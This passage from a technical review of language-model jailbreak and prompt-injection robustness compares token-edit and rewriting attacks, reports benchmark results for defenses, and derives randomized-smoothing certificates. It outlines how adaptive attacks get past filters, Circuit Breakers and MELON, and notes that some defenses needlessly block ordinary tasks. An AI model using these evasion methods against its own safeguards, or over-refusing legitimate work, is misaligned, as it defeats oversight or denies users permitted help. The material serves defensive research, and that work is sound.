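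Hong and colleagues sorted the attacks in their review of 272 papers first by the attacker's access to the model and then by mechanism, rather than into token edits and rewriting, which is unsurprising given these overlaps. They gave several labels to methods that combined several mechanisms. They also found that leaving out one method could reverse which group of attacks looked stronger, so a claim that one family beats another needs results for the individual attacks.

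### From limits on inputs to limits on replies

Rando and colleagues trace the missing budget to the kind of rule that a defense has to satisfy. In simplified form, the two rules are:

- Images: for every test picture x and every x′ within ε of x, the model gives the label of x.
- Jailbreaks: for every prompt P, the model's reply is not harmful.

The rule for images requires a starting picture, which supplies the label and the point from which distance is measured. The rule for jailbreaks includes no starting prompt, so there is nothing to measure distance from. Rando and colleagues call this a shift from input-dependent to input-independent constraints. They worry mainly that progress becomes harder to measure without a shared limit on attacks. If one team tests a defense against suffixes and another team tests a different defense against role-play, a higher score may only mean that the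 attack was easier.

The attacker also has more options than in vision. Someone who only wants harmful information doesn't need to keep the rest of the model working, so if the weights are public, they can fine-tune the model (train it further) or prune it (delete parts of the network). Allowing this against an image classifier would make the test pointless, because anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it fail. At the other extreme, a user can supply a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The reply breaks the rule but teaches the user nothing, and researchers have no agreed standard for excluding such prompts.

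For many requests, though, whether a reply is harmful does depend on the prompt. Instructions for opening a front door are a reasonable reply to someone locked out of their own house, but not to someone trying to enter the neighbour's. Elsewhere in the paper, Rando and colleagues describe safety properties as context-dependent. Their argument works best for material that a developer would withhold from everyone, such as instructions for building explosives. For more ordinary requests, the developer still has to decide the right reply to each prompt.

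A model that refused everything would satisfy the jailbreak rule, but a useful model also has to answer harmless prompts. Rando and colleagues recognize this problem when they discuss how to measure usefulness. It makes the evaluation depend partly on the input again, because we can't tell whether a refusal was a mistake without looking at the prompt.

Some researchers think jailbreaks are an easier problem because a developer can prohibit certain replies outright. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats, so its developer can't remove that answer. But a chat model never needs to give instructions for building explosives. If the developer can recognize those instructions in every form, it doesn't matter how the attacker asked for them. The 2025 version of the paper summarizes this view by saying that jailbreak robustness might be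 "conceptually simpler".

Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including separate answers to harmless questions. They are also skeptical of methods that use the model's internal activations to detect a coming harmful reply. Vision researchers tried similar detectors for adversarial pictures, and later attacks got past them. Detection may still work for chat models, but this precedent is a good reason to test it against attackers who know how the detector works. A ban on certain replies seems easier to state than the image rule, but it isn't clearly easier to enforce.

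Another objection is that researchers could have chosen a bounded problem for text but gave up artificial problems to study real attackers, much as Gilmer and colleagues had urged in 2018. Rando and colleagues mention two such bounded problems: jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, and jailbreaks limited to bounded changes to a sentence. They agree that demonstrating real attacks can be valuable, but for scientific progress they recommend small, formal problems, since a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving the open-ended one. Token edits could serve as such a problem even though real attackers aren't limited to them.

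### Sorting attacks by the cause of failure

In *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, Pfau proposes classifying attacks by why the model failed rather than by the form of the input. A "cognition attack" exploits the way a particular model processes its input, by combining useful parts of the network in ways that go wrong. Pfau's examples include GCG suffixes, requests in base-64 (a code that turns data into ordinary characters) and "steering", which usually means altering a model's internal activations. A "generalization attack" exploits a gap in training. For example, training on ordinary questions and answers may not determine what the model should do when a user asks for bomb instructions and says that someone will kill them if they don't build one.

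This division doesn't match the one between token edits and rewriting. A GCG suffix leaves the request unchanged and base-64 changes every character, but Pfau classes both as cognition attacks. The bomb example adds a sentence after an unchanged request, so by action space it is a suffix attack like GCG. Pfau puts it in the other group because the added sentence gives the model a reason to reconsider.

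The cause of a failure may matter more than the form of the attack when a developer chooses a defense. Pfau expects more training data to reduce generalization failures steadily, but is less certain about its effect on cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering the input should help against many cognition attacks because it disturbs the exact string the attack relies on, but a threat keeps its meaning when reworded. These predictions come from a short post without experiments. The categories may also be hard to apply, since a researcher who sees only a prompt and a bad reply can't always tell which kind of failure occurred.

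### When does an attacker have to keep changes small?

A user attacking his own chat session has nobody to hide the prompt from. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues contrast this malicious user with a malicious third party, who plants text or a picture where someone else's model will read it, for example in an email to an honest user whose assistant reads and answers messages. The third party may face stricter limits because the honest user could notice the attack.

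Pictures are the clearest case where researchers can measure a small change. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues attacked three open systems that accept pictures, and the average ℓ2 change they needed ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They started from random noise and allowed changes of practically any size. They saw no inherent reason to keep the changes small, and reported the distances only to show how easy the attack was. A user who uploads a picture to his own session can use one that looks like static.

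Qi and colleagues tested both situations. They started either from noise, allowing any pixel values, or from a photograph of a panda, where they kept every pixel within 16/255 of its original value. They optimized each picture to make the model produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with other harmful instructions. A single panda picture made MiniGPT-4 more likely to comply with requests unrelated to those sentences, including one for help with a murder. The picture acts much like a universal suffix, because it occupies its own part of the input and leaves the written request unchanged.

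The budget around the panda only makes the picture look ordinary, whereas in image classification it keeps "panda" the correct label. The model should refuse because of the written instruction, and it should still refuse if the panda is replaced with a bicycle or pure noise. Looking ordinary is useful to someone who wants an honest user to upload the picture, but it is irrelevant to whether the model's reply is harmful.

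Some studies formally bound the attack, but with a budget too large to preserve what the picture shows or hide the change. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tests jailbreak pictures at 16/255 and 128/255, and concentrates on the larger budget because it makes the attack stronger. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain gray rectangle, since no color value is more than 128 steps from the middle of the scale.

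For planted text, the limit on what an attacker can write depends on who reads the document. An attacker editing a contract has a starting text, and a reason to change little of it if the owner knows the contract well and may notice a new paragraph. If the attacker sends an email instead, the recipient has no original to compare it with, so the message only has to look normal. If an automated system processes the email and nobody opens it, the message doesn't even have to look normal.

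Rando and colleagues describe these attacks, known as prompt injections, as unbounded too, because an attacker can hide instructions in harmless text of any length or spread them over several interactions. This is true of the class as a whole, but a particular case, such as the contract, may still have a limit. The number of changed tokens would be a crude measure of that limit, because an owner might overlook a long addition in an appendix but immediately spot one changed digit in the price.

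Prompt injection also resembles image classification in that researchers can often check directly whether an attack succeeded. The attacker often wants a specific action, such as sending an email, so researchers can check whether the email was sent and don't need a judge to decide whether a piece of writing is harmful. Rando and colleagues note, however, that a realistic test requires a working assistant with tools, and many studies simulate this setting and still use a language model as the judge.

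## Do defenses built against token edits hold against rewriting?

Defenses built against token edits often stop rewriting attacks too, if the attacker wrote the text without knowing about the defense. They do much worse against attackers who can keep revising the text based on the defended model's replies. Better token search also defeats many of these defenses, so their failures are not always specific to rewriting.

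### Ready-made attacks on a small model

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested six defenses on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. Two randomly replace or mask about a quarter of the tokens in a prompt, and another model then repairs the text before it reaches Vicuna. These are forms of randomized smoothing, which the next section explains. A perplexity filter rejects improbable text. In-context defense adds examples of refusals to the prompt, and self-reminder adds a safety instruction. Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) adds a defensive prompt that its designers optimized against attacks.

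The table shows how many of 50 harmful requests ended in a refusal, so higher is better for the defender.

| Defense | GCG suffix, no access to defense | AutoDAN, no access to defense | In-context examples, no access to defense | I²-GCG suffix, full access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0% | 4% | 66% | 0% |
| perplexity filter | 72% | 52% | 66% | 0% |
| in-context defense | 70% | 96% | 82% | 0% |
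| self-reminder | 60% | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| PAT | 94% | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| random token replacement | 98% | 94% | 16% | 82% |
| random token masking | 98% | 94% | 30% | 86% |

AutoDAN evolves readable text to go before the request. The in-context attack uses no search, because the attacker starts the prompt with five invented examples of an assistant complying, then adds the request.

Random token replacement raised refusals under the GCG suffix from 0% to 98%, as expected, since a suffix tuned token by token depends on its exact tokens. But against the in-context attack, the same defense made Vicuna more vulnerable, lowering refusals from 66% with no defense to 16%. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 13 points for the 66% figure and 10 for the 16% figure, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

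Chen, Wei and colleagues don't explain the drop. Perhaps the five examples repeat the same pattern, so enough of it survives the noise, while the request loses the words that would have made Vicuna refuse. The drop may also look larger than it is because their judge only looks for refusal phrases. If the noise garbled the request and Vicuna answered some harmless question instead, the judge would still have counted a jailbreak.

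Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, scored the same GCG attacks on undefended Vicuna-7B with 19 automated judges and got success rates from 0% to 95%. Two judges that only match strings gave 0% and 93%. Language models used as judges also differed, with GPT-5 giving 56% and GPT-4 giving 88%. Chen, Wei and colleagues used one judge throughout, so their comparisons between defenses are more reliable than their percentages, except where a defense garbles the prompt.

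The in-context attack is also a rough stand-in for rewriting, because it leaves the request in place. Both smoothing defenses worked well against AutoDAN, which also adds readable text. The defenses also did less harm on other models. On Llama-3-8B, token replacement lowered refusals under the in-context attack from 86% to 73%, and masking lowered them to 69%. On Llama-2-7B, refusals stayed at 100%.

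The perplexity filter did not change any of the three models' refusal rates (66%, 100% and 86%) under the in-context attack, which uses ordinary sentences.

### Token search with access to the defense

Chen, Wei and colleagues built I²-GCG, the attack in the last column of the table, as a stronger version of GCG. It searches for a 20-token suffix while the defense is running, so it can find one that gets past both the defense and the model. They tested it against the four defenses without randomness, each on three models. Refusals fell to 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and to 2% in the other, PAT on Llama-2-7B.

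Self-reminder is the most extreme case. With it, Llama-2-7B refused every time under all six ready-made attacks, but never under I²-GCG with full access. An attacker with access to the model's internals therefore doesn't need to rewrite anything to beat this defense. Chen, Wei and colleagues add that such defenses may still be useful, because most real attackers know much less.

They also measured which parts of the attack mattered on Llama-3-8B with the perplexity filter. The success rates below are averages over three runs of 50 prompts, again scored by the keyword judge.

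| Version of the attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| up to 500 search steps | 99.3% |
| 100 steps | 88.0% |
| 100 steps, choosing candidate tokens with gradients | 42.7% |
| 100 steps, starting every search from the same suffix | 36.0% |
| 100 steps, ignoring the filter during the search | 8.0% |

A researcher who attacked the bare model and then switched on the filter would have concluded that the filter stops 92% of attacks. Luck can also make a single run misleading. The version with gradients succeeded 42%, 82% and 4% of the time in its three runs.

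Weak search can create an apparent gap between token edits and rewriting even when there is no added defense. In *TeleAI-Safety*, GCG succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 3% to Qwen-2.5-7B. Simply putting the request into the past tense succeeded on 48% and 45%. These models' safety training might therefore seem to stop token edits but not rewording. But LAA, which combines a template with random search, reached 33% on Llama-3.1-8B and 68% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On the second model, at least, much of the gap came from GCG's search. (The rates appear to be averages over the 19 judges.)

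I²-GCG did worse against randomized defenses. Refusal rates stayed between 80% and 88% with the two token-smoothing methods, and between 62% and 68% with SmoothLLM, which alters characters. Chen, Wei and colleagues think these numbers are much too optimistic, since random changes make it hard to tell during the search whether a new token helped. They also argue that a 20-token suffix can change what a request means. That argument is stronger for a detector of harmful requests than for a chat model, because an attacker whose suffix made the request harmless wouldn't get a harmful answer.

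The in-context attack supports their doubts more directly. Without access to the defense, it got past token replacement on Vicuna in 84% of cases, while I²-GCG succeeded in only 18% with full access. This shows that a defense can withstand the strongest available token search and still fail against text that anyone could write. It doesn't show that a better suffix exists, because the in-context attack isn't limited to 20 tokens.

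### A wider range of rewriting attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested 13 attacks against five defenses on two open models. Their requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful behaviors, and an automated judge scored the replies. They report each defense's relative cut in attack success,

cut = (success without the defense − success with it) / success without it.

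For example, a cut of 90% takes a success rate of 97% down to about 10%. The results for Llama-3-8B include:

| Attack | What the attacker submits | Success, undefended | Cut by Llama Guard | Cut by Circuit Breakers | Cut by Hidden State Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-Adaptive | the request in a template, with an optimized suffix | 97% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| BON | the request with many small random edits | 11% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
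| PAIR | a rewritten prompt | 37% | 0% | 76% | 97% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | a rewritten prompt, using strategies learned earlier | 40% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| PAP | a persuasive rewrite | 39% | 36% | 96% | 100% |
| ReNeLLM | a rewrite nested inside another task | 66% | 27% | 61% | 100% |
| CodeAttacker | the request inside a coding task | 57.5% | 93% | 29% | 100% |
| ActorBreaker | several messages in one conversation | 68% | 52% | 24% | 46% |

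Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, comes closest to the expected pattern. On one model, it stopped LLM-Adaptive completely and did nothing against PAIR or AutoDAN-Turbo. On the other, Mistral-7B, it cut the success of LLM-Adaptive by 99%, PAIR by 25% and AutoDAN-Turbo by 31%. A likely reason is that a prompt with a suffix still contains the original request, which the classifier can recognize, whereas a rewrite can disguise it. But Llama Guard also caught nearly all the CodeAttacker prompts on both models, so changing the form of a request doesn't always hide it.

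Circuit Breakers is a form of fine-tuning meant to disrupt the internal activations that lead to harmful replies. It cut the success of three of the rewriting attacks by 76% to 96%, but transferred poorly to ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker. On Mistral-7B, by contrast, it cut ActorBreaker's success by 63% and CodeAttacker's by 80%, but PAIR's by only 47%. It also cut the success of DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, by 23% on Mistral-7B and 97% on Llama-3-8B. Results on one model therefore don't reliably predict which kinds of rewriting will succeed on another.

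Hidden State Guard also uses the model's internal activations, but it uses them to decide whether to block a prompt before the model answers. It stopped nearly every attack that fits in one English prompt, whether the attacker had edited tokens or rewritten the request. It was weaker against attacks spread over a conversation and against Multijail, which translates requests into other languages. Xu and colleagues recommend testing such defenses against attackers who know how the defense uses those activations. None of these 13 attacks was designed with that knowledge.

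Xu and colleagues also compared undefended models, including several commercial ones:

| Model | LLM-Adaptive | ReNeLLM | ActorBreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 81% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 79.5% | 35.5% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 68.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 0% | 73% |

Four of the six models resisted LLM-Adaptive almost completely, but all four were vulnerable to at least one of the other two attacks. Part of this gap may again come from the search. LLM-Adaptive works best with access to the model's output probabilities, which developers of commercial models can hide, so the attacks that scored 0% may have had little to guide their search.

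Rewriting can also use far fewer tokens. On Llama-3-8B, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens per goal and ReNeLLM about 5,700. An attacker could make nearly 80 ReNeLLM attempts with the tokens needed for one LLM-Adaptive attack. Repeated attempts are useful because ReNeLLM's results varied a lot from one to the next.

*TeleAI-Safety* includes a slightly newer model, GPT-5 from August 2025. Of 15 attacks, the most successful were a cipher (61%), the rewriting method TAP (56%) and Morpheus, the benchmark's own multi-turn attack (51%). The average success rate was 28%. None of the 15 was a GCG-style suffix search, so the results can't be used to compare token edits with rewriting. Models released in 2026 may behave quite differently from those in these comparisons.

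### Training on small changes

Developers could also use adversarial training on chat models, teaching them to refuse even under the worst small change. Searching over tokens at every training step is slow, so some methods change the embeddings instead, which gradients can adjust directly. If e(x) is the list of embeddings for a harmful request x, the method chooses the model's weights to minimize

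the average over x of max L(e(x) + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is low when the model refuses. C-AdvIPO, one of the 29 defenses in *TeleAI-Safety*, is of this kind. Latent adversarial training adds the change δ to activations in the model's inner layers instead.

Such training might carry over to rewriting. The altered embeddings don't have to match real tokens, so the training includes changes that no suffix could make, and the model may learn to respond to what the user wants rather than to the wording. But a prompt that retells the request as a story lies far outside the small region around e(x), so low loss within that region doesn't guarantee low loss on the story.

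PAT, a related method, optimizes a defensive prompt while also optimizing attacks against it. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, PAT raised refusals under AutoDAN from 4% to 98%, and under the in-context examples from 66% to 82%. On the two Llama models, refusals with PAT were at least 96% under both attacks. Optimizing against one kind of attack therefore helped against others in these tests, but only when the attacker had no access to PAT. With full access, token search alone removed almost all the protection.

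Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried to break 12 defenses by adapting the attack to each one. Every attack followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the result, and keeping and revising the better candidates. In one version, a language model without safety training wrote the attacks, and reinforcement learning made its more successful strategies more likely. For each harmful request, this model ran 32 sessions of five attempts and received the defended model's reply and a score after every attempt. The researchers also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

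Against Circuit Breakers, this attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests. Xu and colleagues had reported much better results, with PAIR's success falling by 76% on Llama-3-8B. PAIR also adapts to the model's replies, but it doesn't retrain the attacker model against the defense. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had another advantage over an ordinary chat user, because part of its score came from the probability the target model assigned to harmful text. The other part came from an automated classifier, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

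Nasr and colleagues attacked robust prompt optimization (RPO), another defensive prompt, with both rewriting and token edits. Reinforcement learning, which could write whole prompts, succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests, and a GCG token search succeeded on 96%, so rewriting was hardly necessary here either. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with RPO and without it.

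Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with early adversarial training in vision. Networks trained on a fixed set of prepared attacks mostly learned to resist that set. Mądry and colleagues instead searched for new attacks throughout training, but the resulting robustness covered only the kind of change that the search included. This comparison suggests that training a chat model against freshly optimized suffixes could make it robust to suffixes without making it much more robust to rewriting.

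Training on attacks can still slow an attacker down. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions planted in the text it processes. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it 5% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary Llama. An automated search that could revise its attack text still succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% for ordinary Llama. However, the typical successful attack took 37 queries instead of 14. The extra queries could matter if a service blocks accounts after repeated suspicious requests.

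### Automated search and human attackers

Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who spread a jailbreak over several messages could get past the defenses of the time. Nasr and colleagues later directly compared human attackers with automated search, though they studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out tasks with tools such as email while an attacker plants text in the material it reads. The attacker can plant any text, so both kinds of attacker were rewriting freely.

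In the automated search, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised earlier attempts using the assistant's replies and a score from another model. For the human test, the researchers ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could see the assistant's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether there was a defense. Both tests normally used the benchmark's automatic check of whether the assistant had carried out the planted instruction.

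Spotlighting marks which text the assistant should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. MELON reruns the assistant with a harmless task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

| Defense | Ready-made attacks | Automated search | Human submissions, without → with defense | Ordinary tasks completed |
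| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 30% | 100% | – | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28.8% → 43.7% | 75% |
| prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 4.4% → 3.0% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 2.9% → 4.8% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 9.3% → 23.8% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | – | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | – | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 2.7% → 0.3% | 58% |

The human figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human percentage is also the share of all submissions that worked, including those from beginners, while the search percentage is the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working text within 800 tries. This difference in measurement makes the search look far stronger than the people, so the columns can't show which was better.

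Human success rates rose under three of the five defenses with figures in the table. The defenses may not have caused the increase, since people may have improved with practice, or skilled entrants may have spent more time on some challenges than others. The success rate fell by a large amount only under MELON, and people still submitted 69 successful attacks against it across all the models.

Attacks on MELON also show how knowing a defense can help an attacker. Without any description of MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3 70B. With a full description, it reached 95% by writing instructions that apply only when the assistant is doing the user's real task, so MELON's second run shows nothing suspicious.

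For a fairer comparison, Nasr and colleagues took 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense that both people and the search had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69%. People had an advantage, though, because up to about 500 of them attempted each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people each attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

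The paper also states that competitors beat every challenge, but some of its tables list success rates of 0.0%, such as those for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Protect AI on two settings of GPT-5. Either the successes were so rare that they rounded to zero, or the claim and the tables don't cover the same attempts.

The underlying model often mattered more than the defense. Without a defense, ready-made attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. That rate fell to 47% with Spotlighting but was 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would also produce high success rates on this model, though they did not test that.

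### The cost to ordinary users

Some of the more resistant defenses in the AgentDojo tests also blocked a lot of legitimate work. With PIGuard, the search succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest rate in the table, but the assistant completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. It is unclear how much of PIGuard's resistance would remain if its developers tuned it to interfere less. Protect AI's filter interfered with ordinary tasks just as much and stopped fewer attacks. It also flagged as attacks some of the secrets that attackers were trying to steal and removed them from the text, so the researchers had to leave those scenarios out of its score.

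Xu and colleagues report much milder side effects from the defenses they tested on Llama-3-8B. Llama Guard, Hidden State Guard and self-reminder caused little or no loss of accuracy, and Circuit Breakers caused a small loss. But their test consisted mainly of mathematics and logic problems, plus questions about American football. Such questions don't resemble attacks, so even an overcautious defense would be unlikely to block them. A better test of needless refusals would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a locked-out resident asking how to open their own front door.

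## How is robustness to small prompt changes proved?

Most of these proofs replace a single decision with the average of many decisions on randomly altered copies of the input. If an attacker changes the input only slightly, the altered copies look much the same, so the average can't move far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated exactly how far it can move for images. Proofs for text are similar, but they mask or replace tokens instead of adding noise to pixels.

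### Adding noise to a picture

Cohen and colleagues use randomized smoothing, the voting method that the Shadow Attack targeted. They turn any image classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often across many noisy copies of a picture x. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and f labels a share p of the noisy copies of x as A. This share is the clean score. An attacker then moves the picture an ℓ2 distance d to a new picture x′. To prove that g still outputs A, we need to know how low the score could be for x′.

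A neural network is too complicated to analyze directly, so the proof considers the worst classifier that would still have a clean score of p. This classifier has to label a share p of the copies of x as A. To do the most damage, it should choose noisy pictures that are common around x but rare around x′. For a noisy picture z, the likelihood of getting z from x′ divided by the likelihood of getting it from x is

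exp((‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x′‖²) / 2σ²).

This ratio rises steadily as z moves in the direction of the attack and does not change when z moves at right angles to it. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, with A on the side of the original picture and B on the other side.

Only the distance to that boundary matters now. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a distance.

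1. A share p of the copies of x must fall on the A side, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x.
2. The attack moves the picture d closer, leaving a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) − d.
3. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the share of copies still on the A side.

For any classifier with a clean score of p, therefore,

score after a shift of d ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The smoothed classifier keeps its answer as long as that answer's score stays above one half, which is guaranteed for any shift of size d < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, the certified radius is about 1.0. A shift of 0.5 leaves a score of at least 0.84, and a shift of 1.0 could bring it down to one half.

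Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a classifier with the same p could change its answer just beyond this one. A real network may well be more robust than its certificate shows. No one can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from many noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. Each certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong.

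On ImageNet, their best networks were correct and certified on 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 can move one color value across its whole range, or 1,000 of them by 8 steps out of 255. More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognize. Accuracy on unattacked pictures fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.00.

### Masking tokens

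Chen, Wei and colleagues apply this argument to a detector of harmful prompts. The detector scores each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed version makes many copies of the prompt, masks each token in each copy with probability β, and averages the detector's scores. The system treats the prompt as harmful if the average is at least a threshold τ.

Suppose an attacker substitutes d tokens in a harmful prompt. The noisy copies fall into two groups:

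- All d changed positions are masked. This happens with probability β^d, since the detector masks each position independently. The attacker's changes are then invisible, so the original and attacked prompts give identical copies and identical outputs.
- At least one changed position is visible. This happens with probability 1 − β^d. In the worst case, the detector outputs 1 for every such copy of the original prompt and 0 for every such copy of the attacked one.

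Copies with a visible change can account for at most 1 − β^d of the clean score p. The copies that hide every change must supply the rest, and they supply just as much to the attacked prompt's score. Therefore,

score after d substitutions ≥ p − (1 − β^d).

With p = 0.9985, β = 0.1 and τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, this gives:

| Substitutions | Chance that all are masked | Guaranteed score | Certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
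| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0985 | yes |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0085 | yes |
| 3 | 0.001 | −0.0005 | no |

The lower bound for three substitutions is negative, so it guarantees nothing, because a score can't be negative anyway. Three substitutions might still fail to fool the detector, but this argument can't prove that they will. Certifying three substitutions would require a clean score of at least 0.99905.

The certified radius is limited even with a perfect clean score. When p = 1, the guaranteed score is β^d, which falls below the threshold beyond four substitutions at β = 0.1 and beyond seven at β = 0.25. Raising β increases this limit but also hides more of the request, which usually lowers p. For a Llama-3-8B detector on ordinary short requests, Chen, Wei and colleagues certified an average of 1.82 substitutions at β = 0.1 and 1.44 at β = 0.25. When they repeated each request five times, so that some copy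 of the important words nearly always stayed visible, the averages rose to 3.88 and 6.84, close to the limits.

Replacing tokens with random ones instead of masks gives a slightly stronger certificate for the same clean score, but the advantage almost disappears with a large vocabulary. With random replacement, an attacked prompt can produce any noisy copy that the original can, though perhaps with a very different probability. The proof sorts these copies by the same kind of ratio as in the image case to find the worst detector. In practice, random replacement can also give a lower clean score than masking, since stray words may mislead a detector more than masks do.

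### Why the threshold is so low

A threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ means that the system blocks a prompt if the detector flags about one in 22,000 noisy copies. The certificate depends heavily on the threshold being this low. In the example, two substitutions reduce the guaranteed score from 0.9985 to 0.0085, which is still above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector could not certify even one substitution, because the guaranteed score would fall to 0.0985. With a threshold of 0.5, no clean score would be high enough to certify even one substitution at β = 0.1.

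Chen, Wei and colleagues found the same with their measured scores. In six test configurations, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average certified radius to zero, whether they masked tokens or replaced them at random.

With such a low threshold, even very rare false alarms can block a harmless prompt. The researchers chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of general tasks for chat models. They caution that the result isn't an independent estimate of how often the system would block harmless prompts in general.

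A low threshold also requires a lot of computation. To be 95% confident that a harmless prompt's score is below one in 22,000, a system would need to check about 65,000 noisy copies with no alarms. The researchers used a million copies of each harmful prompt for their certificates. With 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking in the six configurations would have fallen from 1.64 to 1.39 because of the less precise estimate of p.

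### How many tokens have been certified?

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested detectors on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG. Each detector was a language model instructed to classify prompts. The table gives the average number of substitutions certified at β = 0.1, when the noise and the attacker's changes could fall anywhere in the prompt.

| Model used as detector | Masking | Random replacement |
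| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The best average, 2.02 for GPT-4o, means that on a typical request, no replacement of two tokens could get the prompt past the detector. If the detector reaches a typical score on the lock-picking request in the earlier example, this includes all of the roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ two-word changes to it. The next section discusses how much further such a guarantee could go before it covered prompts that should get a different answer, which depends on what the prompts mean.

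Each certificate is valid with at least 99% confidence, but the researchers didn't adjust for testing many prompts at once. Across 50 prompts, the chance of overestimating at least one clean score could therefore be as high as about 40%.

They report a much larger average radius, 6.41 tokens, for Llama-3-8B with random replacement in what they call the suffix-attack setting. The name suggests that the detector can resist any suffix of about six tokens, but the certificate covers something else. They prepare each prompt as follows:

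1. Keep the first 10 tokens of the original request fixed, with no noise.
2. Add 20 repetitions of a padding string after the request.
3. Apply noise, with β = 0.25, to everything after the first 10 tokens, including both the rest of the request and the padding.

The radius counts token substitutions within that noisy region. If each word of "Explain how to pick the lock on my neighbour's front door" is one token, the fixed part ends at "front", so the certificate would cover changes to "door" and the padding, but not replacing "pick" with "paint". It also doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens, or an attack that overwrites 20 tokens of padding, because that makes far more than six substitutions.

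The radius is larger partly because the first 10 tokens stay readable, so the detector can often recognize the request under heavier noise. With masking, the average radius rose from 3.87 at β = 0.1 to 12.35 at β = 0.5. At β = 1, the radius becomes infinite because the system hides everything after the tenth token, so no change to that text can affect the decision. However, a detector that ignores the rest of a prompt would be of little use.

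All these certificates apply to the detector, not to the chat model's reply. Chen, Wei and colleagues also considered proving that a chat model won't begin its reply with "Sure", the opening that many suffix attacks aim for, but an attacker could choose a different opening. A third option is to average a judge's verdicts on the model's replies to noisy prompts. The same mathematics applies, but they expect useful guarantees to be hard to obtain.

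### Keeping a random subset of tokens

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method called Certified Semantic Smoothing. It makes copies of the prompt, each of which keeps a fixed number of the user's tokens, chosen at random, and hides the rest, instead of deciding separately whether to mask each token. Every copy keeps the chat template and the developer's instructions, because the user can't change them. The model then refuses or complies with each copy, and the method uses the majority decision.

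Ordinary models cope badly with text that has so many gaps, so the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to give the correct safety decision on prompts with randomly hidden tokens.

Suppose the user's message has n tokens, the system keeps m of them, and the attacker has substituted r. The chance that none of the attacker's tokens is among those kept is

ρ = C(n − r, m) / C(n, m).

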